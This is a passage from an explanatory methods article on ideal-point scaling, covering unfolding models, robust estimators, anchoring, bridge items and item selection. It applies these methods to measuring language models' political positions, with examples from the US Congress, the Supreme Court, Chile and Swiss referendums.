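Because the θ² terms cancelled in the formula, the chance of a yes on a given item can't rise over one part of the scale and fall over another. Suppose the five legislators hold a fifth vote, and Birch, Cole and Dunn vote yes while Ash and Ellis vote no. No single cutpoint separates the two sides. If the five are evenly spaced, the best-fitting β is zero, and the model treats the vote as uninformative even though it separates the middle from the ends.

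In about a quarter of the divided Supreme Court cases that Duck-Mayr and Montgomery studied in *Ends Against the Middle*, the most liberal and most conservative justices were on the same side. One example is *Comptroller of the Treasury of Maryland v. Wynne* (2015), in which a majority struck down a state tax under the "dormant Commerce Clause", a doctrine that limits how states can burden trade with other states. Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas dissented because they thought the doctrine did not exist. Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan dissented because they accepted the doctrine but thought it allowed the tax. The paper found that a standard model's curve for this case was almost flat, meaning that a justice's position barely changed the predicted vote.

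In Congress, the same pattern can put individual members in the wrong place. In February 2019, the House voted 300 to 128 for a funding bill to avoid a government shutdown. Conservative Republicans opposed it because it did not fund a border wall. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and three other left-wing Democrats, known as the Squad, opposed it because it did not cut immigration detention enough. On a bill that mostly divides Democrats from Republicans, the model counts the Squad's no votes as votes with the Republicans. After more than 540 votes in that Congress, NOMINATE placed Ocasio-Cortez to the right of most House Democrats.

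To solve this, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery adapted an unfolding model from psychology. It assumes that people judge a proposal by its distance from their own position, without comparing it to a second outcome. Support is highest among people whose position matches the proposal and falls on both sides. A "no" can therefore be an objection from the left or from the right, and the model adds the probabilities of the two to get the probability of a "no". A member's other votes determine which objection is more likely.

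With the unfolding model, the Squad became by far the most liberal members of the House, while most other members hardly moved. On votes up to June 2019, the model classified 95.3% correctly, barely more than the 95.2% for one-dimensional NOMINATE. It did much better on the Squad's votes on the final passage of bills, at 95.5% against 88.8%. On data simulated from a standard model, its positions correlated at 0.997 with the standard estimates, so it seems to lose little accuracy when the two ends of the political spectrum don't vote together. However, it is harder to fit, because several very different solutions can fit the same votes.

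Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *$\ell_0$-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, keep the standard formula and look for individual votes that don't fit it. They add a separate adjustment for every legislator on every bill:

Pr(yes) = F(βθ − α + γ)

Here F is the S-shaped curve for normal errors, and γ is zero for nearly all votes. Each nonzero γ adds a fixed penalty, so the method uses one only when a vote is very far from what the member's position predicts. The γ then accounts for the difference, and the vote no longer moves the member's estimated position toward the other party.

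The effect was large for Ocasio-Cortez, who moved from 0.475 to 0.032 on a ranking where 0 is the most liberal member of the 116th House and 1 the most conservative. The ranking includes Republicans, so 0.475 is near the middle of the whole House and toward the right of the Democratic Party. Some Republicans moved toward the conservative end. Thomas Massie, a libertarian who often votes against his party, went from 0.755 to 0.989.

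To test the method, the researchers simulated votes based on an earlier Congress and reversed up to 80 votes for each of four very liberal Democrats. With 80 reversals each, the standard method misplaced these members by more than 0.6 units, while the new method misplaced them by at most 0.2. On real data, the new method flagged nine of 13 votes that Voteview's Jeffrey Lewis had identified as likely protests by the Squad. It missed the remaining four, on which other members had also voted unexpectedly.

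The unfolding model treats the "no" as evidence that Ocasio-Cortez is far to the left, while the robust estimator sets it aside and relies on her other votes. Both methods put her where most observers would, but that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers already believed the standard score was wrong. The standard score was a reasonable description of how often she voted with other Democrats, but a misleading measure of the policies she wanted.

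UChicago News' *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds* describes a third model, by Fowler and Lewis, which allows for protest votes in the House from 1889 to 2022. They define a protest vote as a majority-party member's vote against a bill that the member would otherwise support. Only about 1% to 3% of votes fit that description, but allowing for them can substantially change individual members' estimated positions.

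### When the reason for a "no" is unknown

Ocasio-Cortez's speeches showed that her standard score was misleading, but a language model that answers "no" to a bill gives no such context. It might say no because the bill goes too far, because it doesn't go far enough, or for a reason unrelated to left and right, such as a vague-sounding title or a general tendency to say no. The standard formula moves the model toward the side that opposed the bill in every case.

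A model with consistently left-wing answers could therefore look moderate if it rejects Democratic compromises as too weak. This might partly explain why some of the models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested looked more conservative when compared with members of Congress than when compared with voters. This can't be confirmed from the votes alone, because a truly moderate model could produce the same pattern.

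The methods designed for Congress only partly solve this problem. An unfolding model can distinguish left-wing objections from right-wing ones, but it has no category for objections that are neither. The robust estimator requires unusual votes to be rare. The proof that its positions are well defined assumes that such votes involve fewer than half of respondents and fewer than half of items. That assumption is reasonable for Congress, where protest votes are a few percent of the total. Language models may answer for non-political reasons much more often, and on many more items.

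Researchers can, however, question a language model in ways they can't question Congress. They could put the same bill to the model many times and offer separate answers for "no, this goes too far", "no, this doesn't go far enough" and "no, for another reason". The reason the model chose might not be what produced its original "no". But if it usually picked "doesn't go far enough" on Democratic bills, a moderate score would be hard to defend.

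With few items, a single ambiguous answer can greatly change the estimated position. In the worked example with the standard normal prior, the respondent's most probable position was 0.04. If the respondent's answer of no on the spending freeze had nothing to do with politics and the analyst leaves it out, the estimate becomes 0.39. If the respondent opposed the freeze because it was too mild, the correct estimate is even further to the right.

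## Putting models and people on the same scale

The spending freeze in the worked example had its cutpoint at 0.5. That number depends on the scale's zero, unit and direction, which the analyst has to choose because the votes don't determine them. The predicted chance of a yes depends only on βθ − α, and an analyst can change θ, β and α together without changing that difference. In every row of this table, the same legislator has a 95% chance of supporting the freeze.

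| Change to the scale | θ | β | α | βθ − α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Flip left and right | −2 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Shift everyone by 10 | 12 | 2 | 21 | 3 |
| Stretch tenfold | 20 | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |

The flip reverses the sign of every θ and every β. The shift adds a constant c to every position and βc to each bill's α, so β(θ + c) − (α + βc) = βθ − α. The stretch multiplies every position by a constant and divides every β by it. Each change applies to all respondents and bills, so the fit to the whole table of votes stays the same.

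Fixing the positions of two respondents is enough to set a one-dimensional scale. Clinton and colleagues, for example, put the liberal senator Edward Kennedy at −1 and the conservative Jesse Helms at +1. The analyst can instead give the positions a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, but this doesn't determine which end of the scale is liberal. A two-dimensional scale requires fixing the positions of three legislators.

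Bafumi, Gelman and colleagues (2005), in *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation*, explain that if nobody fixes the direction of the scale, averaging over the scale and its mirror image gives every justice a position of zero. One remedy is to require a clearly conservative justice, such as Antonin Scalia, to have a positive position. A centrist such as Sandra Day O'Connor makes a bad anchor, because her position is close to zero whichever way the scale runs. They recommend plotting the anchor's plausible positions after the fit to check that they don't cluster around zero, which would mean the anchor was a poor choice.

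A language model would also make a poor anchor, because nobody knows in advance which side it belongs on. In their Supreme Court exercise, Aldahoul and colleagues used Scalia as the conservative anchor and Ruth Bader Ginsburg as the liberal one.

### Linking two groups

Anchors set the scale for one group. If senators vote on one set of bills and voters answer a survey about something else, each group gets its own scale, and nothing relates the two. *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?* (Lewis and Tausanovitch, 2013) shows how a bridge item, one that both groups answer, links the two scales.

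Suppose researchers have scaled people and language models separately. To convert a model's position θ* to the human scale, they need a shift δ₁ and a stretch δ₂:

θ = δ₁ + δ₂θ*

If the bridge item works the same way in both groups, its two sets of parameters give the conversion:

δ₂ = β*/β and δ₁ = (α − α*)/β

For example, the tax cut might have β = 2 and α = −1 among people, but β* = 1 and α* = −2 among models. Then δ₁ and δ₂ are both 0.5, and a model at 3 on the model scale is at 2 on the human scale.

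Checking the conversion takes a second bridge item, because a single item always produces a conversion, even a wrong one. The spending freeze has β = 2 and α = 1 among people, so the conversion from the first item predicts β* = 1 and α* = 0 among models. If the models' answers give a β* near zero instead, the freeze divides people by ideology but doesn't divide models that way, and no single conversion fits both items.

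Researchers can ask a language model how it would vote on any bill, so bridge items are easy to find. It is harder to show that the model's vote on a bill reflects its political position in the same way a senator's vote does.

### Whether an item means the same to both groups

Political scientists had this dispute over citizens and politicians. In 1963, Warren Miller and Donald Stokes compared the views of members of Congress with those of their constituents and reported how closely the two correlated. Christopher Achen objected that a high correlation doesn't show that members' views are close to their constituents' views. If every member were two points to the right of their district, the correlation would be perfect, but every member would still disagree with their district. Joint scaling was meant to answer Achen's objection by measuring both groups in the same units.

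Bridge items put two groups on the same scale only if each item has the same α and β in both groups. Lewis and Tausanovitch doubt that this holds for survey respondents and senators. Respondents make snap judgements, while senators have staff to brief them and may see a different issue in the same bill. For example, a bill that appears to be about the environment may really be about which districts get energy spending.

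Lewis and Tausanovitch tested the assumption that item parameters are the same for legislators and the public, using two datasets. One came from a survey that described 27 Senate votes and asked people how they would have voted. Respondents learned, for instance, that an amendment would require gun makers and sellers to include child safety locks. The researchers fitted the data once with the same item parameters for both groups and once with separate ones.

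| Votes and answers predicted correctly | Separate parameters | Same parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Senators, shared items | 88.3% | 81.4% |
| Survey respondents, shared items | 76.0% | 75.9% |
| Everyone, all items | 83.4% | 83.2% |

The loss of accuracy was almost entirely among the senators. Survey respondents greatly outnumbered them, so the shared parameters followed the respondents' answers. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a researcher who checked only that figure would have missed the problem. The other dataset had 8,219 survey respondents and 629 elected officials, and accuracy for the officials fell by a similar amount, from 88.4% to 82.3%.

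The assumption also leaves the distance between the groups very uncertain. In the first dataset, requiring equal parameters worsened the fit. Then moving every senator by half a standard deviation worsened it further by about the same amount, as did nearly doubling the senators' spread instead. An analyst who accepts the worse fit from equal parameters has little reason to rule out either of these changes.

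Jessee (2016), in *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites*, also warns that joint scaling can go wrong, and offers a way to check each case. The analyst estimates the item parameters from legislators alone and uses them to place voters, then does the reverse. If the positions stay much the same, joint scaling is reasonable. They stayed much the same in a 2008 survey linked to Congress by eight policy questions, so the assumption behind joint scaling does not always fail badly enough to matter.

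Binding, Koedam and Steenbergen point out that an item can have a substantively different relationship to ideology in different groups, so parameters that differ between groups aren't necessarily a measurement mistake. If a question splits voters by party but gets the same answer from every language model, its wording may have confused the models, or their developers may have trained them all toward that answer, which would be a finding about the models.

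For language models, the assumption seems safest in the voter survey, where models and people answer the same short questions. It is weaker for Congress, because members know far more about a bill than a prompt contains. Aldahoul and colleagues left out committee and procedural votes, for which they could not easily give the models enough context, but this only reduces the problem.

Lewis and Tausanovitch's test of this assumption requires enough models to estimate separate item parameters. With about 40 models, many from the same developers, those estimates would be rough. A researcher with only one model can still calculate the share of its answers that the human scale predicts and compare it with the share for people at the same position. If the scale predicts 85% of a moderate senator's votes but only 60% of the answers from a model with the same score, it describes the model much less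 well.

### Four ways to anchor a language model

The choice of anchor determines what a model's score means.

| Method | Who shapes the scale | Meaning of a model's score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint scaling | People and models | Position among everyone in the fit | Models can change the scale |
| Projection | People only | The human position that best fits the model's answers | Produces a score even if no human position fits well |
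| Expert scale | Experts who rate parties | The rating expected for a party with the same votes | A model may vote unlike any party |
| Constructed profiles | Whoever writes the profiles | Resemblance to an imagined liberal or conservative | The profiles may be wrong |

In joint scaling, the researcher adds the models to the table of votes and estimates α, β and θ together. In projection, the researcher estimates α and β from people alone, then uses those values to estimate each model's θ. Adding another model doesn't change a projected scale, which makes it easier to compare versions. Aldahoul and colleagues used joint scaling for most of their results, but they projected the models onto a scale fitted only to voters when they compared models before and after post-training.

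The two methods give nearly the same result when people vastly outnumber models. If an analyst standardises positions across all respondents, adding models also moves the zero point. Suppose the people average 0 and every added model is at −1. Adding 41 models to 60,000 voters lowers the overall mean by less than 0.001, adding 42 models to 1,327 legislators lowers it by 0.03, and adding 40 models to 16 justices lowers it by 0.71. In the last case, resetting the mean to zero puts the average justice at +0.71, even though no justice changed a vote.

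Fixing the zero with human anchors solves only part of this problem, because the models' answers still help determine each item's α and β. At most nine justices vote on a Supreme Court case, so if all 40 models answer, they supply at least 40 of every 49 votes. For 305 of the 1,749 cases, there were no recorded votes by individual justices, so the models alone determined those items' parameters. The scale will mostly reflect whatever separates the models from one another, which may be ideology but could also be how they read case summaries.

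The results of Lewis and Tausanovitch suggest that if models and justices were scaled together, the justices' votes would be the ones the scale predicted poorly. A researcher could avoid this with projection, by scaling the justices first, using only cases on which they voted, and then placing each model on that scale without letting it affect the others' positions.

In the Congress data, the models make up only 3% of respondents and probably barely move the scale, because the parties divide so sharply. But they make up a larger share of the votes on any one bill, because no legislator voted on everything from 2007 to the present. The 42 models would supply about 9% of the votes on a House bill, where at most 435 members vote, and about 30% on a Senate bill. Refitting the scale without the models would show whether their larger share affects the results.

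### Using experts' ratings of parties

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* takes the scale for its benchmark, PoliBias, from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey rather than from the votes. In that survey, political scientists rate European parties on an economic left-right dimension and on GAL-TAN, which runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist.

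| Country | Motions | Period | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2,701 | 2022–2024 | 15 |
| Norway | 10,584 | 2018–2024 | 9 |
| Spain | 2,480 | 2016–2025 | 10 |

The researchers kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the preamble often contains persuasive language. They didn't assign the models a role, and told them to vote for or against each motion, or to abstain if they chose to in the Spanish case. They tested eight general models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, plus one Norwegian and one Spanish model. All of them are now well behind the leading systems. Invalid answers were rare, except from Mistral-7B, which gave them on 15% of the Dutch motions.

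The team used partial least squares to connect votes to the experts' ratings. This form of regression finds combinations of votes that vary with the ratings. They fitted it on parties alone, then applied the same weights to the models' votes. As a check, they left out one party at a time and predicted its ratings from its votes. The predictions accounted for 81% to 97% of the variation in the ratings.

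This check shows that the mapping works for parties, which doesn't guarantee that it works for language models. The Norwegian data has more than 1,000 motions for every party, which means many sets of weights could reproduce the parties' ratings and still put a model in different places. A second regression method gave very similar placements, which is some reassurance. Parties also vote for reasons that don't apply to a model. For example, a governing party may reject an opposition motion it likes to keep its coalition together.

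The models generally landed on the centre-left. In Norway they were close to the Labour Party and the parties to its left. In Spain they fell between the moderate left and the centre, well away from the conservative People's Party and the far-right Vox. The models' positions in Spain also formed a nearly straight diagonal line. A linear mapping would produce this pattern if the models differed mainly in one habit, such as how often they vote for a motion, but a real ideological difference could produce it too.

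The Dutch results are harder to interpret. When the team counted matching votes, the models agreed most with left-wing and progressive parties, including the Socialist Party and the Party for the Animals. But on the expert GAL-TAN scale they scored about 5 to 6, near the Christian Democrats, while most of the progressive parties scored 1 to 2. The difference may arise because the regression, unlike an agreement score, gives more weight to motions that track the ratings. A model that votes for almost every motion will often agree with any party that does the same, whatever that party's ideology. Its left-leaning and right-leaning votes can also cancel out in the regression and leave it near the middle.

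Experts in different countries may also use the rating scale differently, so a 5 from Dutch experts may not mean the same as a 5 from Spanish experts. De la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues (2023) examine this with anchoring vignettes, descriptions of imaginary parties that experts in every country rate. If experts rate the same imaginary party differently, they are using the scale differently. Until researchers have ruled that out, comparing a model's placement with parties in the same country is safer than comparing its scores across countries.

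### Attaching a party's name to a motion

PoliBias also includes an experiment that needs no common scale. The researchers gave each model the same motions again, attributing every motion to each of the country's parties in turn. They compared each answer with the one the model gave when no party was named.

The index is the share of motions the model switches to supporting when a party's name is added, minus the share it switches to opposing. If the name changes 30 of 1,000 answers from against to for, and 80 from for to against, the index is −5%. The motion stays the same, so a consistent change must come from the name.

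Support fell most consistently when right-wing parties were named, including the Dutch PVV and Forum for Democracy, Norway's Conservatives and Progress Party, and Spain's People's Party and Vox. GPT-4o mini showed this pattern strongly in all three countries. Increases in support were smaller and followed ideology less closely. Llama 2's support rose for many parties, while Mistral's fell for nearly all the Norwegian ones. The Norwegian model's support rose when the Socialist Left was named but fell for the far-left Red party and the Conservatives.

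This is stronger evidence of a slant than the placements, because it compares each model with itself and doesn't depend on expert ratings or a regression. It also matters for bridge items, because if a bill's description names its sponsor, a model's vote partly measures its reaction to the sponsor's party. Politicians react to sponsors too, but not necessarily to the same degree, so removing the name for the model alone may not make the two votes equivalent. Researchers can measure the effect by scaling the model's answers with and without the names.

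### Building a liberal and a conservative

Researchers can also create the reference points themselves. In *Building an Archetype*, Chumacero (2026) had human coders and language models judge how eight ideological types, such as a socialist, a conservative and a libertarian, would vote on proposals in Chile's Constitutional Convention of 2021–2022. The coders saw the proposals but not how the convention's members had voted. Chumacero then calculated how often each member agreed with each type and compared the results with those from standard scaling of 4,609 votes.

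Chumacero filtered proposals by the size of the smaller side, because proposals on which all eight types would vote the same way cannot be used to distinguish them. A proposal that three types support and five oppose scores 3. Without this filter, the left-wing profiles gave consistent results whichever language model built them, but the right-wing profiles' results depended more on the model. After Chumacero kept only proposals that divided the types, every language model's profiles pointed in the expected direction, although one model's right-wing profile remained less distinct.

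The study tested the profiles on politicians. Using them to anchor language models would add a risk of circularity, because the model that builds the conservative profile may share the slant that researchers want to measure. If the profile makes conservatives look more moderate than they are, the right-hand anchor will be too close to the centre, and every score that depends on it will change. Using human coders or comparing profiles built by several models would reduce this risk. Some researchers instead fine-tune models to act as liberal and conservative baselines, but these also need to be checked against real people.

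A high correlation with human votes is not enough to validate a profile. Chumacero found that the left-right order could also be reproduced very well without any knowledge of the proposals, by using the voting records of the convention's most extreme members as profiles. Where legislators have voted on the same items, a real liberal and a real conservative can therefore serve as anchors instead of constructed profiles. Constructed profiles are more useful for items that no suitable person has voted on, such as the 305 court cases without recorded votes by individual justices.

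## How the choice of questions changes the result

However an analyst anchors a scale, someone has to choose its items. In the US House of Representatives, majority-party leaders largely decide which bills reach the floor. The Supreme Court picks its own cases, and researchers write survey questions. If a language model's position changes when the items come from a different source, its score partly reflects the choice of items.

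*The Importance of Legislative Voting Procedures* quotes Poole and Rosenthal's reply that, for Congress, this objection is "logically correct but empirically irrelevant", because Congress records votes on such a wide range of matters. That is a reasonable defence of a scale for ordering legislators, but it is less convincing for a language model, which may react to features of a bill that never divided the members. Most other legislatures don't routinely record votes, so their records may be less representative.

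Even legislators' scores depend on the kind of data behind them. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) compared NOMINATE scores, which are based on roll-call votes, with scores that combine several sources. Both showed that moderates break with their party more often than extreme members do, but the relationship looked stronger with NOMINATE, probably because the same votes were used to measure both the members' positions and their disloyalty.

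Selection is more severe at the Supreme Court. The justices turn down 99% of the people who ask them to hear a case, according to Oregon State University's *Court Procedures*. Kastellec and Lax, in *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics*, complain that researchers rarely take this into account, and the legal scholar Vladeck says the same of most public discussion of the Court. Johnson (2023) compared the cases the Court decides after full argument with its "shadow docket" of emergency and summary orders. The justices looked more polarised in the argued cases, and choosing which questions to answer within a case made their decisions more divisive. A scale fitted to argued cases therefore shows how the justices divide on an unusually contentious set of questions.

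### Three placements in the United States

Aldahoul and colleagues took items from all three sources. The 2026 revision of their study covers 43 models, though a few are missing from each exercise. The prompt for Congress assigned the model the role of a House member, described a bill and asked it to answer yay, nay or abstain. The prompts for court cases and survey questions followed the same pattern.

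| | Congress | Supreme Court | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,221 floor votes since January 2007 | 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026 | 46 policy questions from the CES |
| People on the scale | 1,327 members | 16 justices | 60,000 respondents per survey |
| Who chose the items | Mainly party leaders | The justices | Survey researchers |
| Where the models landed | Between the two parties on the first dimension | Mostly moderate, to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy | On the Democratic side, most of them near strong Democrats |

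The models may appear moderate on congressional votes partly because many bills pass with support from both parties, and a vote for such a bill is weak evidence of which party a model resembles. Aldahoul and colleagues also calculated, for one recent Congress, the average share of Democrats and of Republicans who voted the same way as each model. Every model was closer to one party, but most only slightly. The small version of Llama 3.1 leaned toward the Democrats and the large version toward the Republicans. Aldahoul and colleagues offer another explanation for the moderation, that the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is conservative, so the models' votes scatter.

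GLM 5 Turbo's switch from conservative on bills to liberal on survey questions seems to be caused by the change of items, but its survey position may be based on very few answers. When the researchers reworded the survey prompt, they could compare its answers on only 19% of the items, on average. On one group of questions from 2024 it scored 4.41, where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 the average strong Republican. A score that far outside the human range is more likely to reflect missing answers than a political view. Phi 3.5 MoE's switch in the opposite direction is better evidence that the choice of items matters, because the same comparison covered 89% of its items.

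Aldahoul and colleagues give conflicting descriptions of the models' position on the second congressional dimension, which they associate with civil rights and social justice. They call the models more liberal on it than even most Democrats, but they also place the models well above the Republican members on an axis whose positive end they describe as conservative. Since the direction of a fitted dimension is arbitrary, the most likely explanation is that they described the axis the wrong way round in one place. Checking where a few members with well-known civil rights records fall would show which description is correct. Until then, the finding is not safe to cite as evidence that the models lean either way on this dimension.

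### A questionnaire and a ballot in Switzerland

Barmettler asked many of the same models two sets of questions about one country's politics, and so comes closer than the American studies to isolating the effect of the questions.

The first set is the 2023 edition of the voting-advice questionnaire Smartvote. Its 75 questions are policy proposals, such as whether to introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and each comes with arguments for and against. The possible answers are yes, rather yes, rather no and no, which are scored as 100, 75, 25 and 0. Barmettler dropped eight questions about dividing up a budget, asked 72 models the rest in German and kept the 66 models that answered enough of them. The human benchmark was 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament, who had completed the questionnaire.

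The second set is 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. Nine leading models received the official information booklet in each of Switzerland's four national languages and at three lengths, then voted yes or no, which produced 5,094 responses. The main results come from the shortest German version, a summary without arguments, and cover eight models because Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly every question in that version. Barmettler compared the models' votes with the official recommendations of six parties: from left to right, the Social Democrats, the Greens, the Green Liberals, the Centre, the FDP and the Swiss People's Party.

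| Average for the eight models | Smartvote | Referendums |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a party's left-right rank and agreement with it (ρ) | −0.77 | +0.34 |
| Agreement with the Social Democrats minus agreement with the Centre, in points | +4 | −22 |

A ρ of −1 would mean a model's agreement fell steadily from the leftmost party to the rightmost. On Smartvote, most of the eight models came fairly close to −1. On the referendums, the slope disappeared or reversed slightly. Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 points and with the FDP by only 6, and five of the eight models agreed most with the Centre. The test for a difference between the two sets of questions gave p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with eight models, which means ρ rose for every model.

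Barmettler also reports that a model's position on Smartvote did not predict which side it favoured in the referendums (ρ = −0.25). This is much weaker evidence, because with eight models a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant. The models also gave such similar answers on Smartvote that there was little difference between them to use for prediction. Leading models from different families agreed with one another 92.3% of the time by this measure, while politicians from the same party averaged 88.6%.

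Two models voted no on most proposals. Grok 4.20 supported 3 of the 48 and Mistral Large supported 8. Barmettler labelled yes as the progressive answer on 23 proposals and the conservative answer on 17. Grok rejected 91% of the first group and 94% of the second, while Mistral rejected 78% and 88%. Neither model's difference between the groups was statistically significant, so the pattern looks like a preference for the status quo, or a tendency to answer no, rather than a left-right position.

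Language made little difference to some models and a very large one to others.

| Model | Same answer in every language | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
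| Mistral Large | 50% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Mistral opposed most proposals in German but supported most of them in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. It supported 82% of the proposals in the Romansh questions it answered, but it refused 42% of the questions, and counting those refusals as no would cut its support to about 48%. The shifts between languages don't seem to match the voting gap between German-speaking and French-speaking Switzerland. The proposals that divided the two regions most were not the ones on which the models' German and French answers differed most, although with 48 votes the test would fail to detect a moderate correlation almost half the time.

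### Why the two Swiss results differ

Barmettler concludes that the models are "progressive in principle" and "centrist in practice". But a respondent with one fixed position can also produce both results if the two sets of items split the parties in different places. Suppose a left party is at −2, a centre party at 0, a right party at 2 and a model at −0.8. If we ignore random error, the model agrees with the parties on its side of an item's cutpoint.

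| Items | Agreement with left party | Agreement with centre party | Agreement with right party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with a cutpoint of −0.4 and 10 with a cutpoint of 1 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 10 with a cutpoint of −1.4 and 10 with a cutpoint of 1 | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The model appears close to the left on the first set of questions and close to the centre on the second. The only difference is that the second set includes proposals too left-wing for it to support. Swiss ballots plausibly contain more such proposals than Smartvote does, because campaigners who collect enough signatures can force a vote on a proposal that parliament opposes.

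Barmettler fitted a two-dimensional map to the Smartvote data for politicians alone, then projected the models onto it. The average model was closest to the Green Liberals and the Centre, not the Social Democrats. The models were clearly to the left of the average member but close to the middle of the party system.

Scaling the referendums would help to test this, because the estimated cutpoints would account for where each proposal split the parties. Six party recommendations are far too few to estimate the cutpoints, but members of the National Council vote on most such proposals before the public does, and those votes could be used instead.

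Barmettler prefers an explanation based on concrete trade-offs. Left-wing parties recommend a yes vote more often because they more often want change. A model that becomes cautious when asked about a specific bill with trade-offs will therefore agree with them less, without having moved to the right. Grok and Mistral behave this way. When asked in German, the other six models supported between 45% and 65% of the proposals, so general caution can't fully explain their results.

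The contrast between principle and practice is also weaker than it sounds. A minimum wage of 4,000 francs is a concrete policy, and the Smartvote questions came with opposing arguments that the main referendum prompt left out. When Barmettler gave the models longer texts that included the arguments, each model kept 81% to 96% of its answers. If concrete proposals generally moved models towards the centre, the effect should also appear in other countries. The PoliBias models voted on thousands of real motions and still came out centre-left in Norway and Spain, though they were much older.

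DeepSeek V3.2 agreed with the Centre on 88% of the referendums. The official summaries may have hidden which side was which, as Aldahoul and colleagues suggest for American bills, but that would not explain such strong agreement. A model that can't tell the sides apart votes more or less at random and matches every party about half the time, which would flatten the slope.

DeepSeek agreed with the government's recommendation almost exactly as often, on 89%. The two figures fit deference to authority as well as they fit centrism, though Barmettler takes the similarity as a sign of centrism and not of deference. The summaries were official texts, and the way they presented each proposal may have led a model to agree with the government. Rewriting the summaries from an opponent's point of view would show how much the wording contributed.

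The change from four answer options to two matters less. Smartvote gives partial credit, so "rather yes" against "yes" counts as 94% agreement, while a referendum vote either matches or doesn't. This lowers agreement on the referendums and makes the 37-point fall hard to interpret. But the Smartvote formula slightly favours parties whose members give moderate answers, which should have raised agreement with the centre on the questionnaire and so made the observed shift smaller.

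### Votes the models may remember

GPT-5.4's answers matched the winning side in 47 of 48 referendums. The results may have been in its training data, since models train on large amounts of news and most of these referendums took place before the models came out. Agreement with the government can't explain the match, because no model's answers matched the government's position more than 89% of the time.

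The close votes make memory a more likely explanation. In 13 of the referendums, the winning side got 55% of the vote or less, and GPT-5.4 matched 12 of those results. A voter in the middle of the electorate would be near the cutpoint on these questions and would side with the winner only slightly more than half the time. A voter with a 55% chance of matching each result would match at least 12 of the 13 about once in 200 attempts. Five of the other seven models matched between 38% and 62% of the close results.

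Barmettler checked whether the models had memorized results by comparing referendums held before each model's release with those held after it. Cohere's Command A matched 80% of the earlier results and 75% of the later ones, and Llama matched 75% and 63%. Neither drop was statistically significant, but each model had only eight later referendums, so even a large effect could have gone unnoticed. GPT-5.4 came out too late for this check to be useful. The release date is also an imprecise cutoff, because a model's training data ends some time before it.

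The differences between languages are more informative. A model that simply recalled results would give the same answer in every language. Llama and Mistral did not, so they were probably doing something else. GPT-5.4 was almost perfectly consistent across languages, as a model recalling results would be.

Memory of the vote results could explain which parties GPT-5.4 agrees with, although Barmettler argues that even perfect memory would not explain the models' agreement with parties. A model that repeats the results agrees with each party exactly as often as the electorate did, regardless of how it would otherwise answer. Memory is a weaker explanation for DeepSeek, which matched only 70% of the results. At least some of the shift toward the centre therefore has another cause, and the difference in cutpoints seems the simplest explanation.

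A model may have learned who sponsored a bill and how each party voted, as well as the result. An American bill from 2009, for example, has had many years to attract such coverage. This information makes the model's vote more like a politician's, because politicians also know who is on which side. But two models that would respond in the same way to the policies themselves can then differ on the scale because one can identify more of the bills.

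### Choosing better items

"Yes" should be the left-wing answer on about half the items and the right-wing answer on the other half. A respondent that always votes no would give the conservative answer on 23 of the 40 referendums that Barmettler labelled, and would look slightly right-wing for that reason alone. On a fitted scale, which weights answers by β, the two groups of items should also have about the same total weight.

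The cutpoints should cover the whole range in which models might fall. In the logistic model, the information an item gives about a respondent is

β²p(1 − p)

where p is that respondent's chance of a yes. An item with a β of 2 provides 1.00 unit of information about someone at its cutpoint, 0.42 about someone one unit away and only 0.07 about someone two units away. In the voter survey, many models were close to strong Democrats, so a question that splits Democrats from Republicans barely distinguishes one model from another. Separating them takes questions on which liberals disagree among themselves.

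The β² in the formula favors items that discriminate sharply. But keeping only those items mostly leaves issues that already divide along party lines, which can't reveal whether a model has an unusual mix of views. It is better to drop items with a β near zero and keep the moderately informative ones.

The person choosing the items may also have a stake in the result. Kisaalita (2020) examined more than thirty years of the votes that three interest groups picked for their ratings of legislators: the liberal Americans for Democratic Action, the American Conservative Union and a teachers' union, the National Education Association. Kisaalita found that the groups' choices reflected their political motives. A small subset of votes didn't necessarily distort ideal points, but the result depended on the kinds of votes in it. Researchers who study language models can guard against biased selection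 by fixing their selection rule before they collect any answers. They can also divide the items into random halves and estimate each model's position twice. A large gap between the two estimates would show that the position depends on which items were included.

Removing party and sponsor names is sensible because PoliBias showed that a name alone can change a model's vote. But if models already have trouble identifying which side of a bill is conservative, removing the clearest clue will make their votes scatter more. This is another reason to run the items both with and without names.

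Removing names won't stop a model from recognising a famous bill. One remedy is to ask it in a separate conversation who proposed each bill and whether it passed, then compare its position on the items it recognises with its position on the rest. The safest items are votes held after the model's training data ends, but they accumulate slowly. At the recent rate of about ten referendums a year, Switzerland would need 13 years to supply the nearly 130 informative items needed for a standard error of 0.1. Congress has supplied a little over 60 usable votes a year since 2007, so it would need about two years, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model.

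## Refusals, yes-saying and random answers

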